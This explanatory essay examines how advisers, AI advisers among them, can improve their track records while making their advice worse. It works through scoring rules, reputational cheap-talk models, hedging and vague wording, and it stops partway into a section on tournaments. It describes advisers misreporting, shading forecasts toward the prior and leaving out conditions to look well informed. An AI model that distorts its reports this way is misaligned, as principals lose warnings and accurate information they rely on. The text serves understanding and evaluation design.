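# Advisers who optimize their track record instead of the quality of decisions

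## What a track record measures and what a good decision requires

Governments, companies and individuals often act on advice from people who know more than they do, such as economists, doctors and intelligence analysts, and increasingly on advice from AI systems. They usually cannot check the reasoning behind the advice, so they look at the adviser's track record. This is sensible, but it gives advisers a reason to improve their track records, and some ways of doing so make their advice worse.

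The *principal* is the person or organization that receives the advice and bears the results of the decision. The adviser has some private evidence, which economists call its *signal*, about the true state of the world, and sends the principal a forecast or recommendation. An *evaluator*, often the principal itself, later compares these reports with events. The adviser's *record* is the scored history of its reports, and its reputation, meaning what others believe about its ability, rests largely on that record. A *record-optimizing* adviser does whatever improves its record, whether or not it intends to.

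AI has made the subject more pressing. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that if AI speeds up technological change, people may need AI advice just to understand what is happening, and that those who rely on it more may gain outsized influence. People already cite AI forecasters' results as evidence of their skill. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions one person who reported beating the stock market by 25%, and prediction markets by similar margins. A trust-building scheme for AI strategic advisers would formalize this practice by giving an adviser more authority as its record on lower-stakes questions grows. A government might first check an AI system's forecasts on minor matters, and let it guide decisions about war or emergency powers only after a long run of good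 scores.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

*Decision quality* is how well a decision can be expected to serve the principal, given the information available at the time. It does not depend on the outcome. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 92% chance of success has not made a mistake merely because the operation fails. A decision is "a bet", as the decision theorist Ward Edwards put it (quoted in Baron and Hershey's 1988 paper *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*), so it should be judged by the stakes and the odds.

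People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, with the odds stated, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that 8% of patients do not survive. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician had the same information in both versions. Across seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good. The effect appeared again in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants.

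Outcomes are still useful as evidence. The students knew everything the physician knew, but most evaluators don't have all the decision maker's information. Baron and Hershey point out that these evaluators can reasonably learn something about what the decision maker knew from what happened, especially when the decision maker has a motive to mislead. Anyone who hires an expert is in roughly this position, which is why track records are worth keeping.

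Decision quality also differs from forecast accuracy. *What is a good forecast?*, by the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), distinguishes three kinds of goodness in a forecast: "consistency" is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster really thinks, "quality" is the match between forecasts and events, and "value" is the benefit to whoever uses the forecast. A forecaster who correctly predicts every evening that the sun will rise has an excellent record, but the forecasts don't help anyone make a decision. A track record measures quality in Murphy's sense, while the principal wants value.

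### Scoring a forecaster

The simplest score is the *hit rate*, the share of calls that turn out right, so 18 correct calls out of 20 give a hit rate of 90%. A forecaster can have a high hit rate without any skill. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an early example. In 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes, in which 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

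Finley's forecasts were nonetheless useful. He issued 100 tornado warnings, and tornadoes followed 28 of them, while another 23 tornadoes came without warning. If a precaution averts all the damage, someone who acted on every warning would have paid for 100 precautions and avoided 28 losses, which saves money whenever a precaution costs less than 28% of the loss. The forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have saved this person nothing.

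One improvement is to ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An adviser who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens, and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and he published this one in 1950.

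A little algebra shows why it works. Say the adviser believes that the probability is q and states p. The score it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on what the adviser says, and the first is zero only when p equals q. An adviser who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 100% gives an expected score of 0.30, and saying 50% gives 0.25. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse expected score.

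Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the evaluator used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, the same adviser would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty, and would learn to exaggerate. The hit rate also fails. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns against using it as the main measure of AI forecasters because it scores forecasts of 51% and 99% the same, and so does not reward honest probabilities.

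*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If it rains on 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance, the forecaster is well calibrated at 30%. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecaster is worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but obviously more useful. The second forecaster does get the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

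Calibration is only one part of a proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how the expected value of any such score splits into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Discrimination is the forecaster's ability to tell cases apart. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the questions, which no forecaster controls once they are set.

### Two advisers and a disaster

Suppose a principal repeatedly faces a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost 100. A precaution costs 20 and always prevents the disaster. Each time, the adviser receives a signal, "danger" or "safe", that is right 75% of the time whether or not a disaster is coming.

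One adviser ignores the signal and always says "safe". Over 1,000 decisions there are 100 disasters, so this adviser is right 900 times, a hit rate of 90%. The principal never takes the precaution and loses 100 in each disaster, for a total of 10,000, or 10 per decision.

Another adviser relays every signal. The signal catches 75 of the 100 disasters and misses 25. It correctly marks 675 of the 900 harmless cases as safe and raises a false alarm in the other 225. The adviser is right 750 times, a hit rate of 75%. The principal takes the precaution 300 times, at a cost of 6,000, and suffers 25 disasters, at a cost of 2,500. The total cost is 8,500, or 8.5 per decision.

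So the adviser with the clearly worse record is the better one to have. For comparison, taking the precaution every time would cost 20 per decision, and perfect foresight would reduce that to 2.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general formula. Write s for the chance of disaster, L for the loss and C for the cost of the precaution. H is the share of disasters that the adviser warns of, and F the share of harmless cases in which it warns anyway. The expected loss per decision is

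sL − s(L − C)H + (1 − s)CF,

which here comes to 10 − 6 + 4.5 = 8.5. The same formula shows how good the signal has to be. With these costs, a signal that is right less than about 69% of the time is not worth following, and the principal really would do better with the adviser who always says "safe".

The principal should take the precaution after a "danger" signal, even though three of every four such warnings are false alarms (225 of 300). The chance of disaster is then 75/300, or 25%, so doing nothing carries an expected loss of 25, while the precaution costs 20. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the general rule, which is to take the precaution when the probability of disaster exceeds the ratio of cost to loss, here 20%. After a "safe" signal the chance is 25/700, or about 3.6%, so the principal should do nothing, and that decision is good even in the few cases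 where disaster follows.

These two probabilities are what the adviser ought to report. An adviser who updates on the signal says 25% after "danger", which happens 30% of the time, and 3.6% after "safe", which happens the other 70%. An honest forecast of q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), so the average is

0.3 × (0.25 × 0.75) + 0.7 × (0.036 × 0.964) ≈ 0.080.

An adviser who always says 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. Both advisers are perfectly calibrated, so the difference of about 0.01 comes entirely from discrimination, and the score ranks the more useful adviser first.

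The table also includes an adviser who reads the signal correctly but overreacts to it, saying 60% after "danger" when the evidence supports only 25%. The flat calls count as probabilities of 0% or 100%, and any probability above 50% counts as a call of "disaster".

| Adviser | Says after "danger" / "safe" | Hit rate | Brier score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "safe" | 0% / 0% | 90% | 0.100 | 10 |
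| Passes on the signal as a flat call | 100% / 0% | 75% | 0.250 | 8.5 |
| Always says 10% | 10% / 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 10 |
| Updates on the signal | 25% / 3.6% | 90% | 0.080 | 8.5 |
| Overreacts to the signal | 60% / 3.6% | 75% | 0.117 | 8.5 |

The adviser who updates and the one who always says 10% have the same hit rate, because neither ever gives a probability above 50%. The Brier score ranks the original pair of advisers correctly only if they state probabilities instead of making yes-or-no predictions.

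An evaluator could instead ignore the forecasts and compare the principal's losses directly, but losses are noisy. If the decisions are independent, it takes about 1,000 of them for the gap between losses of 10 and 8.5 to reach two standard errors. The Brier scores of the adviser who updates and the one who always says 10% differ by two standard errors after about 240 forecasts. The hit rates of the two flat callers differ by that much after only about 50, so an evaluator who uses hit rates quickly becomes confident in the wrong verdict. Scoring forecasts on smaller questions is appealing largely because nobody faces 1,000 strategic crises.

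### What a proper score leaves open

Requiring probabilities and grading them with the Brier score may not solve the problem, because an adviser with a worse score can be more useful. In the last row of the table, the adviser who overreacts has a worse Brier score than the one who always says 10% (0.117 against 0.090), yet saves the principal 1.5 per decision, because 60% and 25% both lie above the 20% threshold and lead to the same action. The Brier score is proper, which means that honest reporting is an adviser's best policy, but this does not guarantee that it will rank two flawed advisers by their usefulness to a given principal. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the evaluator has to choose a rule that suits the use.

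Palmer and Richardson cite Murphy's 1966 result that the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always stating the base rate, equals the economic value of the forecasts averaged over every possible ratio of cost to loss. But a real principal has only one ratio, so a better score may not help them. In the disaster example, the signal changes the right decision only if the precaution costs between 3.6 and 25, so the adviser with the better score is worth nothing extra to a principal whose precaution costs 30.

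Average scores can also be misleading when the events that matter most are rare, as strategic disasters are. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions with even odds and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. One predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. The other knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the rest, and scores about 0.1. The second forecaster has the better average, since lower Brier scores are better, but a principal who fears catastrophe would want the first.

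A careful evaluator could fix much of this by weighting the score to fit the decisions at hand. The assumptions behind the proof of propriety are harder to fix. The proof assumes that the adviser doesn't choose the question and can't influence the event. In practice, an adviser may have a say in which questions it answers, and its answer changes what the principal does. The disaster example also works only if the evaluator can find out whether an averted disaster would have happened, which is often impossible. Finally, the proof assumes that the adviser only wants the lowest expected score, but an adviser with a career ahead of it wants people to believe that it is well informed.

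## Why an adviser who wants to look well informed misreports

Most advisers want the next contract, a promotion or more influence, and these depend on how able others think they are. Economists say that experts have *career concerns* when they care how their present conduct affects these beliefs. An adviser with career concerns may hold back evidence that the principal needs, even if the adviser has no stake in the decision.

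### From managers to advisers

The idea comes from Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first appeared in 1982), which considers a manager whose talent nobody knows for certain, including the manager. Output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers set the next wage by estimating talent from past output. The manager therefore works hard even without a bonus, because extra output looks like talent. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so they aren't fooled, but a manager who slacked off would look less talented. Eugene Fama had argued in 1980 that reputation could often replace explicit incentive contracts. Holmström found this to be true only under narrow conditions.

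The second half of the paper is about judgment, where a manager's concern for reputation does harm. Much of a manager's talent lies in picking good investments, so every investment tests that talent. The test cannot raise the manager's reputation on average, because a rational employer's current belief already equals the average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards. A manager who dislikes risk would therefore rather not invest, and can claim that no worthwhile project turned up. A flat wage doesn't solve this, since rival firms will bid for any manager who comes to look talented.

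### The model with two states

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, apply this reasoning to advice. "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send. Events happen in this order:

1. The adviser receives a signal about the true state of the world. Abler advisers get more accurate signals, but neither the adviser nor the evaluator knows how able this one is.
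2. The adviser sends a message.
3. The evaluator observes the true state.
4. The evaluator compares the message with the state and updates its belief about the adviser's ability, using Bayes' rule.

The adviser's payoff depends only on how able the evaluator thinks it is, and rises with that opinion. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of the field, separates such models from an older kind in which the adviser misleads a decision maker because the two want different decisions. That conflict is absent here because the adviser doesn't care which decision is made.

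In the simplest version there are two states, "safe" and "danger", and two signals, one for each state. An adviser's ability t runs from 0 to 1, and the signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2, so an adviser with t = 1 is always right and one with t = 0 is guessing. Et is average ability, and q is the prior probability of "safe".

Suppose the evaluator expects honest reports. A report that turns out right then raises the adviser's reputation, and a wrong one lowers it, by amounts that don't depend on which state occurred. So the adviser should send whichever message is more likely to be right. For an adviser with a "danger" signal, the chances of danger and safety are in the ratio

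(1 − q)(1 + Et) : q(1 − Et).

Warning is the better choice only if the first term is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to q ≤ (1 + Et)/2. The same argument for an adviser with a "safe" signal gives q ≥ (1 − Et)/2. Honest reporting therefore survives only if

(1 − Et)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + Et)/2.

The upper limit is the accuracy of an average adviser's signal, because an adviser who wants to be right should ignore the signal once the prior is more reliable.

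Suppose half of all advisers are always right and the other half guess. Then Et is 0.5, signals are right 75% of the time on average, and advisers still report honestly for priors between 25% and 75%. An adviser's reputation is the probability the evaluator assigns to the adviser being in the informed half. All of the informed advisers and half of the guessers report correctly, so a correct report gives a reputation of 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. Only guessers are ever wrong, so a wrong report gives a reputation of zero.

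Now suppose the prior probability of safety is 90%, as in the disaster example, so the chance of danger after a "danger" signal is 25%. An adviser that receives this signal expects a reputation of 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50 if it says "safe" and 0.25 × 2/3, or about 0.17, if it warns. Its expected reputation is three times higher if it says "safe", even though the principal ought to take the precaution.

Always saying "safe" can't fool an alert evaluator for long. An adviser who does so is right 90% of the time, so a trusting evaluator would give it an average reputation of 0.60, against 0.50 for an honest adviser. But an evaluator who knows that every adviser says "safe" learns nothing from hearing it, and leaves the reputation at 0.50. The adviser is then no better off, and the principal loses the warnings. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome outside the honest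 range. In an equilibrium, the adviser's strategy is its best one given the evaluator's expectations, and those expectations are correct.

Even inside the range, honest reporting is only one possible equilibrium. There is always another in which the evaluator ignores the reports and the adviser has no reason to make them informative. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the adviser reports a surprising signal only some of the time, about 57% with a 60% prior and the advisers above.

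### Paying for a score and judging ability

Asking for probabilities and grading them with a Brier score may not solve this, although misreporting does raise the adviser's expected penalty if the principal simply pays by the score. In the example, the honest forecasts are 25% after "danger" and 3.6% after "safe". Under that payment rule, saying 3.6% after a "danger" signal adds (0.25 − 0.036)², or about 0.046, to the expected penalty.

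An evaluator judging ability infers the adviser's signal from the forecast. Only an adviser with a "danger" signal would say 25%. If no disaster follows, the evaluator concludes that the signal was wrong and, since informed advisers never get wrong signals, that the adviser is a guesser. The adviser's reputation falls to zero, although 25% was the right forecast on the evidence it had. The adviser again expects 0.17 from honestly reporting 25% and 0.50 from claiming 3.6%.

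Both arrangements attach a number to every combination of forecast and outcome. The designer of a proper score chooses those numbers to reward honesty. When the evaluator infers ability instead, the numbers come from Bayes' rule and the evaluator's beliefs about what each kind of adviser would say, so they need not form a proper score. Here they amount to two-thirds of the hit rate of the adviser's apparent signal, and the hit rate isn't a proper score. The evaluator's inference is still correct, because a wrong signal is evidence of low ability.

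Score-based pay can still help, but it has to outweigh the gain in reputation. Lying raises the adviser's reputation by a third of a point, on a scale from zero to one, and worsens the Brier score by 0.046. If the evaluator expects only these two forecasts, a full point of Brier score would have to be worth about seven times as much to the adviser as a full point of reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen also note that a suitable schedule of payments could restore honesty, but they leave payments out of their model.

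### Finer evidence and coarser reports

With only two possible reports, the adviser has to choose between honesty and an outright lie, and honesty can be better by a comfortable margin. Real evidence usually comes in degrees, so the adviser can also distort its report slightly. Honesty is then an equilibrium only if the adviser can't gain from even a slight distortion, whatever its signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this condition almost never holds. If honesty is optimal for one prior and one payoff function, an arbitrarily small change to them can make honesty suboptimal. The theorem assumes only some technical smoothness and a signal that, when compared with the true state, carries information about the adviser's ability.

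They find two exceptions. In one, the adviser's signal is either exactly right or pure noise, so any report other than the signal has no chance of being exactly right. In the other, every state is equally likely beforehand, so the adviser has no expected answer to lean toward.

In the main examples, when the evaluator takes reports at face value, the adviser wants to shade its report toward what people already expected. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and an adviser's private evidence points to 6%. If the two deserve equal weight, the adviser's best estimate is 4%. The evaluator will judge the adviser by how close its evidence came to the actual figure, so to look well informed, the adviser will claim that its evidence pointed to 4%. A principal who believes this will average it with the expected 2% and plan for 3% instead of 4%.

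A rational evaluator would expect this and correct for it, but the adviser would then have a reason to shade the report again. In equilibrium, reports are vague because each one covers a range of signals, but they are unbiased on average.

*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows how vague an adviser's reports become for one kind of signal. The signal runs from −1, the strongest evidence for one state, to 1, the strongest evidence for the other, and its reliability depends on the adviser's ability. An adviser who wants to look well informed can credibly send at most two different messages, which can convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly.

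Take the simplest case, in which neither direction is favored beforehand. A message's effect on reputation depends on the average signal of the advisers who send it. On average, an adviser gains reputation from a message that understates its evidence and loses reputation from one that overstates it. Suppose there are two warnings, "some danger" and "grave danger". An adviser on the borderline between them has stronger evidence than the average adviser who says "some danger" and weaker evidence than the average one who says "grave danger". The milder warning understates this adviser's evidence, so the adviser chooses it. The borderline then moves up, and the next adviser faces the same choice, until nobody says "grave danger". The same happens to messages in the other direction, so only one message remains for each direction.

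With two equally likely states and average ability of 0.5, advisers' honest probabilities of danger range from 25% to 75%. The principal can learn only whether an adviser's probability is above or below 50%, which it should read as 62.5% or 37.5%. An adviser who believes 51% sends the same message as one who believes 74%, so the message is of little use to a principal whose decision depends on whether the probability is above 70%.

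Finer signals also make honest disagreement with the prior much more fragile. With two signals, advisers of this average ability could report honestly for priors from 25% to 75%. With continuous signals, they can convey information only if the prior is between about 49.3% and 50.7%. Advisers with weak evidence against the prior are the first to stop reporting it. A contrary report then implies stronger evidence, so advisers with the next weakest evidence stop too. If the prior is above two-thirds or below one-third, no adviser can be credible, however good their reputation. Earlier advisers' reports can push the prior this far and so lead later advisers to copy one another.

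The loss of detail is a more general result than these exact figures, which depend on the kind of signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct another kind that allows three messages in equilibrium, and with normally distributed signals a two-message equilibrium exists for every prior.

### Which assumptions matter

Few advisers care only about their reputation. *Professional Advice*, a working paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), gives the adviser a payoff that depends on both reputation and the squared error of the decision. An adviser who cares only about accuracy is honest, but any weight on reputation rules out full honesty. Shading a forecast by one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the expected squared error. This added error shrinks with the square of the distortion, while the reputational gain shrinks only in proportion to it, so some small distortion always benefits the adviser.

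Concern for the principal works better when the adviser has to choose between a warning and an outright lie. In the disaster example, if the adviser hides a warning, the principal loses 5 on average and the adviser gains a third of a point of reputation. So the adviser will warn if it minds the principal losing 15 at least as much as it minds losing one point of reputation.

The model also requires the evaluator to learn what really happened. Otherwise, a given message earns the same reputation whatever evidence the adviser has, so every adviser prefers the same message. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that advisers who care only about reputation then convey no information.

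Often the evaluator sees the outcome only if the principal takes a risk. In one of Holmström's examples, an untalented manager's project succeeds half the time, and a talented manager's succeeds with a probability that only the manager knows. The firm wants the manager to invest whenever that probability is above 50%. Suppose the manager has a 50% chance of being talented, and the firm expects investment in all those cases. Success then raises the firm's estimate of the chance that the manager is talented to 60%, and failure lowers it to 33%. If the project is barely worthwhile, investing leads to an average estimate of about 47%, while doing nothing keeps it at 50%. The manager will therefore invest only if a talented manager's chance of success is at least 75%. If the firm comes to expect that, failure lowers its estimate even further, and the manager becomes more selective. In the only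 equilibrium, the manager never invests.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, study the same asymmetry for an adviser who recommends either a safe or a risky option. They assume that the safe option leaves reputation unchanged. The adviser then recommends the risk only if its chance of success is at least

loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure),

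where both the gain and the loss are the adviser's own. If success would add 0.05 to the adviser's payoff and failure would take away 0.20, it needs to be 80% confident, whatever the stakes for the principal. Lukyanov and Vlasova find that advisers grow more cautious as their reputation rises, provided that failure becomes costlier relative to the reward for success. They also give examples where this condition fails and the pattern reverses.

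The analysis so far assumes that advisers don't know their own ability. The principal does better if they do. With the 90% prior, an adviser who knows it is guessing says "safe", since a warning would probably expose it. An informed adviser who sees danger is certain of it, so it warns and thereby proves its ability. The principal then gets every true warning and no false alarms. If able advisers sometimes make mistakes, however, a false warning no longer proves that the adviser was guessing. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that less able advisers then issue some warnings too, to pass for able ones. In their examples, advisers still always convey some information, however lopsided the prior.

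### How people judge advisers

Real evaluators may not use Bayes' rule. They might instead multiply the weight on each expert's opinion by the probability that the expert gave to what happened, a simple rule that Bayarri and DeGroot analyzed in 1988. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, experts who want more weight will typically misreport under this rule too.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the model in a laboratory with 94 participants. A "reporter" saw the color of a ball's outer shell and reported its color to an "evaluator", who then saw the color of the core. In one urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other the shell's color gave no information about the core's. Neither player knew which urn the ball came from. This setup reproduces the case where half the advisers are informed and half are guessing. The experimenters paid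 reporters in proportion to the probability the evaluator gave to the urn being informative, and paid evaluators by a scoring rule that rewarded honest assessments.

Reporters could misreport only the less likely color, and they chose their plans before seeing the ball. In theory, honesty can be an equilibrium up to a prior of 75%. Once players had some experience, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time with a 60% prior and 37% of the time with an 80% prior. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest, and reporters often misreported even with the 60% prior, where honesty could have been an equilibrium. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported under both priors, 30% were mostly honest under both, and only 15% switched as the theory predicts.

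Evaluators penalized errors too heavily when the prior was 80%. A reporter who wrongly named the likelier color had often chosen it because it was safer, so the error was weak evidence about the urn. Given how reporters behaved, evaluators should have put the chance of an informative urn at 44%, but they put it at 30% on average. This made misreporting less attractive than it would have been with a Bayesian evaluator, but misreporting still gained reporters about 10 percentage points.

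Trust also affected honesty when the prior was 60%. When the experimenters replaced the human evaluators with computers that treated every report as honest, the share of honest plans rose by 17 percentage points. With the 80% prior, there was no clear change. The theory predicts this, because at that prior the reporter gains by misreporting even to an evaluator who trusts the report.

### Long careers and rival advisers

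Most of these models cover a single round of advice. Klein and Mylovanov (2017), in *Will truth out?*, study an adviser who reports over a long period. They find that if the adviser is patient enough and the horizon is long enough, the adviser also has incentives to report honestly, which work against the usual incentive to shift reports toward the prior.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, competition between advisers does nothing to remedy misreporting if their errors are independent and each adviser's payoff depends on its own and its rivals' actual abilities. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, reach a different result for an evaluator who must pick one of two advisers. One adviser knows the truth, the other knows nothing, and the evaluator has some rough knowledge of its own. The paper's main application is training AI chatbots, in which a person compares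 two answers and rewards the better one.

If only one answer fits what the evaluator knows, the evaluator chooses it. If both fit, the evaluator has no reason to prefer either. Hörner and Onuchic show that the informed adviser will tell the truth if the evaluator breaks such ties in favor of the more extreme answer, the one less likely beforehand to seem plausible. This removes the uninformed adviser's advantage from sticking to safe, moderate claims. If the evaluator flips a coin instead, that advantage returns. The evaluator loses nothing by favoring the extreme answer, but a human rater has no particular reason to do so, let alone in the proportions the equilibrium requires.

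## Hedging and exaggeration: how stated confidence is bent

The models of reputation predict that an adviser who wants to look well informed will shift its reports toward what people already expect. This is one kind of *hedging*, which means stating less confidence or making a vaguer claim than one's evidence supports. Other incentives lead advisers to state more confidence than their evidence supports.

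An uncertain forecast can be an accurate report of the evidence rather than a hedge. In the disaster example, where disaster strikes in 10% of cases, an adviser with a "danger" signal ought to say 25%, because the evidence supports nothing stronger. The same adviser would be hedging if it said 15%. An evaluator who can't see the evidence can't tell from a single forecast whether the adviser is hedging. Over many forecasts the hedging may become apparent, because events the adviser puts at 15% will happen 25% of the time.

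### Probabilities pulled toward the middle

A small hedge can hurt the principal a lot while barely affecting the adviser's record. If the adviser says 15% instead of 25% after every "danger" signal, its average Brier score worsens from 0.080 to 0.083, which is still better than the 0.090 of an adviser who always says 10%. But 15% is below the 20% threshold for taking the precaution, so a principal who trusts the forecasts will never take it. The principal's expected loss then rises from 8.5 to 10 per decision, the same as with no adviser.

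A calibration check alone would catch this adviser, who hides part of its evidence, but would miss one who hides all of it by hedging completely. If 10% of the events happen, an adviser who always says 10% is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gives each of the 100 cardinals a 1% chance in the conclave example from Paleka and colleagues. More generally, an adviser can lump together cases it could have told apart, state the average frequency for the whole group, and remain perfectly calibrated.

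The Brier score penalizes both, but the proof that it rewards honesty assumes that the adviser wants the lowest average penalty. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe this indifference to risk as the typical assumption. Many advisers would rather have several mediocre scores than one terrible one. Suppose that an adviser's displeasure grows with the square of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.8 feels four times as bad as one of 0.4. If it believes q and states p, it wants to minimize

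q(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − q)p⁴,

and the best p satisfies

p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/3).

The adviser reports the cube root of its honest odds. If it believes an event is 90% likely, which is odds of 9 to 1, it reports about 68%. It shifts its forecasts toward 50% because a 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens.

In the disaster example, this adviser would say 41% instead of 25% after a "danger" signal, and 25% instead of 3.6% after a "safe" one. Both forecasts are above the 20% threshold, so a trusting principal would take the precaution every time, at a cost of 20 per decision. Hedging toward 50% therefore leads the principal to take far too many precautions, whereas hedging toward the base rate led it to take too few.

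Fear of a bad score matters most when only a few forecasts count. One bad score hardly changes an average over hundreds of independent forecasts, so an adviser who cares about that average has little reason to hedge. But people may remember an expert on wars or epidemics for a single forecast. One known fix is to pay the adviser in lottery tickets, so that it wants the best possible chance of winning the prize, whatever its attitude to risk.

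### Wording too vague to score

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, US military planners thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote in their report to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant this as a warning, but Kennedy read it as encouragement. The invasion failed, yet nobody could have scored the forecast, since "a fair chance" is compatible with either outcome.

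Professional forecasters often use wording that is too vague to score. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 2,315 unconditional forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit. In 372 of them, the analysts used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to translate into a number. Another 381 had a number but no clear outcome, usually because the analysts had not described the event precisely enough. As a result, about a third of the forecasts could not be clearly scored. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts could be coded.

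The analysts may have been describing unclear situations. But an adviser who cares about its record could use vagueness selectively, giving numbers when it is confident and saying "might" when it is not. This is similar to choosing easy questions, except that the adviser seems to have answered the hard ones too. An evaluator can discourage this by scoring every "might" as 50%. When Mandel and Barnes did so as a check on their results, the average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097, which was still good.

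### Leaving out the conditions

Advice often holds only under certain conditions. For example, a doctor might recommend a treatment only for patients who develop particular symptoms. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) shows why an expert might leave out such a condition, even if following the full advice would take no effort.

In Davies's model, an expert advises on an action that is equally likely to be good or bad. The expert can give simple advice ("take the action") or conditional advice ("take the action only if X happens"). X helps predict whether the action is good only if the expert is competent. Nobody, including the expert, knows whether the expert is competent. The expert wants the advisee to choose correctly but also wants to seem competent.

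Simple advice is right half the time whoever gives it, so the advisee learns nothing about the expert from the outcome. Conditional advice is right more often, but its outcome is also evidence of whether the expert is competent. Suppose the expert has a 25% chance of being competent, and conditional advice is right 90% of the time from a competent expert and 50% of the time from an incompetent one. Conditional advice is then right 60% of the time overall. The advisee's belief that the expert is competent rises from 25% to 37.5% if the advice is right and falls to 6.25% if it is wrong. Weighted by their probabilities, these two beliefs still average 25%.

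Let ψ(π) be the value to the expert of being thought competent with probability π, on a scale where a correct choice by the advisee is worth 1. Conditional advice raises the chance of a correct choice by 0.1, so the expert gives it only if

0.1 ≥ ψ(0.25) − [0.6 × ψ(0.375) + 0.4 × ψ(0.0625)].

The right-hand side is the expected loss of reputation. If ψ is a straight line, the loss is zero, and if ψ curves upward, the expert expects to gain from the test, so in both cases the expert includes the condition. The loss is positive only if ψ is concave, meaning that each further gain in perceived competence is worth less than the one before. The expert leaves the condition out if ψ is concave enough for this loss to outweigh the gain in accuracy. Holmström's risk-averse manager is in the same position.

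One of Davies's examples uses ψ(π) = w√π, where w measures how much the expert cares about reputation. The expected loss is then about 0.033w, so the expert omits the condition once w exceeds 3.07, when reputation matters about three times as much as getting this decision right. That is plausible for someone who hopes to be hired again. Davies calculates that if an expert expects to advise ten more times and discounts each occasion by a further 5%, the accuracy payoffs from those occasions are together worth 7.6 times the present one.

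The argument applies only if the advisee doesn't know which conditions matter, because one who did could blame the expert for leaving them out. Davies had the early COVID-19 pandemic in mind, and notes that this assumption became less accurate as people shared information about vaccination outcomes. An evaluator may also miss this kind of hedge because "take the action" sounds more decisive than advice with conditions.

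Davies also considers an expert who keeps the job only if the advisee's belief stays at or above some threshold. If the threshold equals the current belief of 25%, the expert is certain to keep the job with simple advice but has only a 60% chance with conditional advice. With the numbers above, the expert will leave out the condition if the job is worth more than a quarter of a correct decision. But if the threshold is 30%, simple advice guarantees dismissal. The expert can then keep the job only by giving the condition and being right, and so has a strong incentive to give it.

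### When only the top places pay

Evaluators often rank forecasters and reward only the best. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster". Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions, ranks models by how well they predict, and recruiters use the results to hire developers. Forecasters in such contests want to beat the others, and a good expected score matters to them only if it helps them win.

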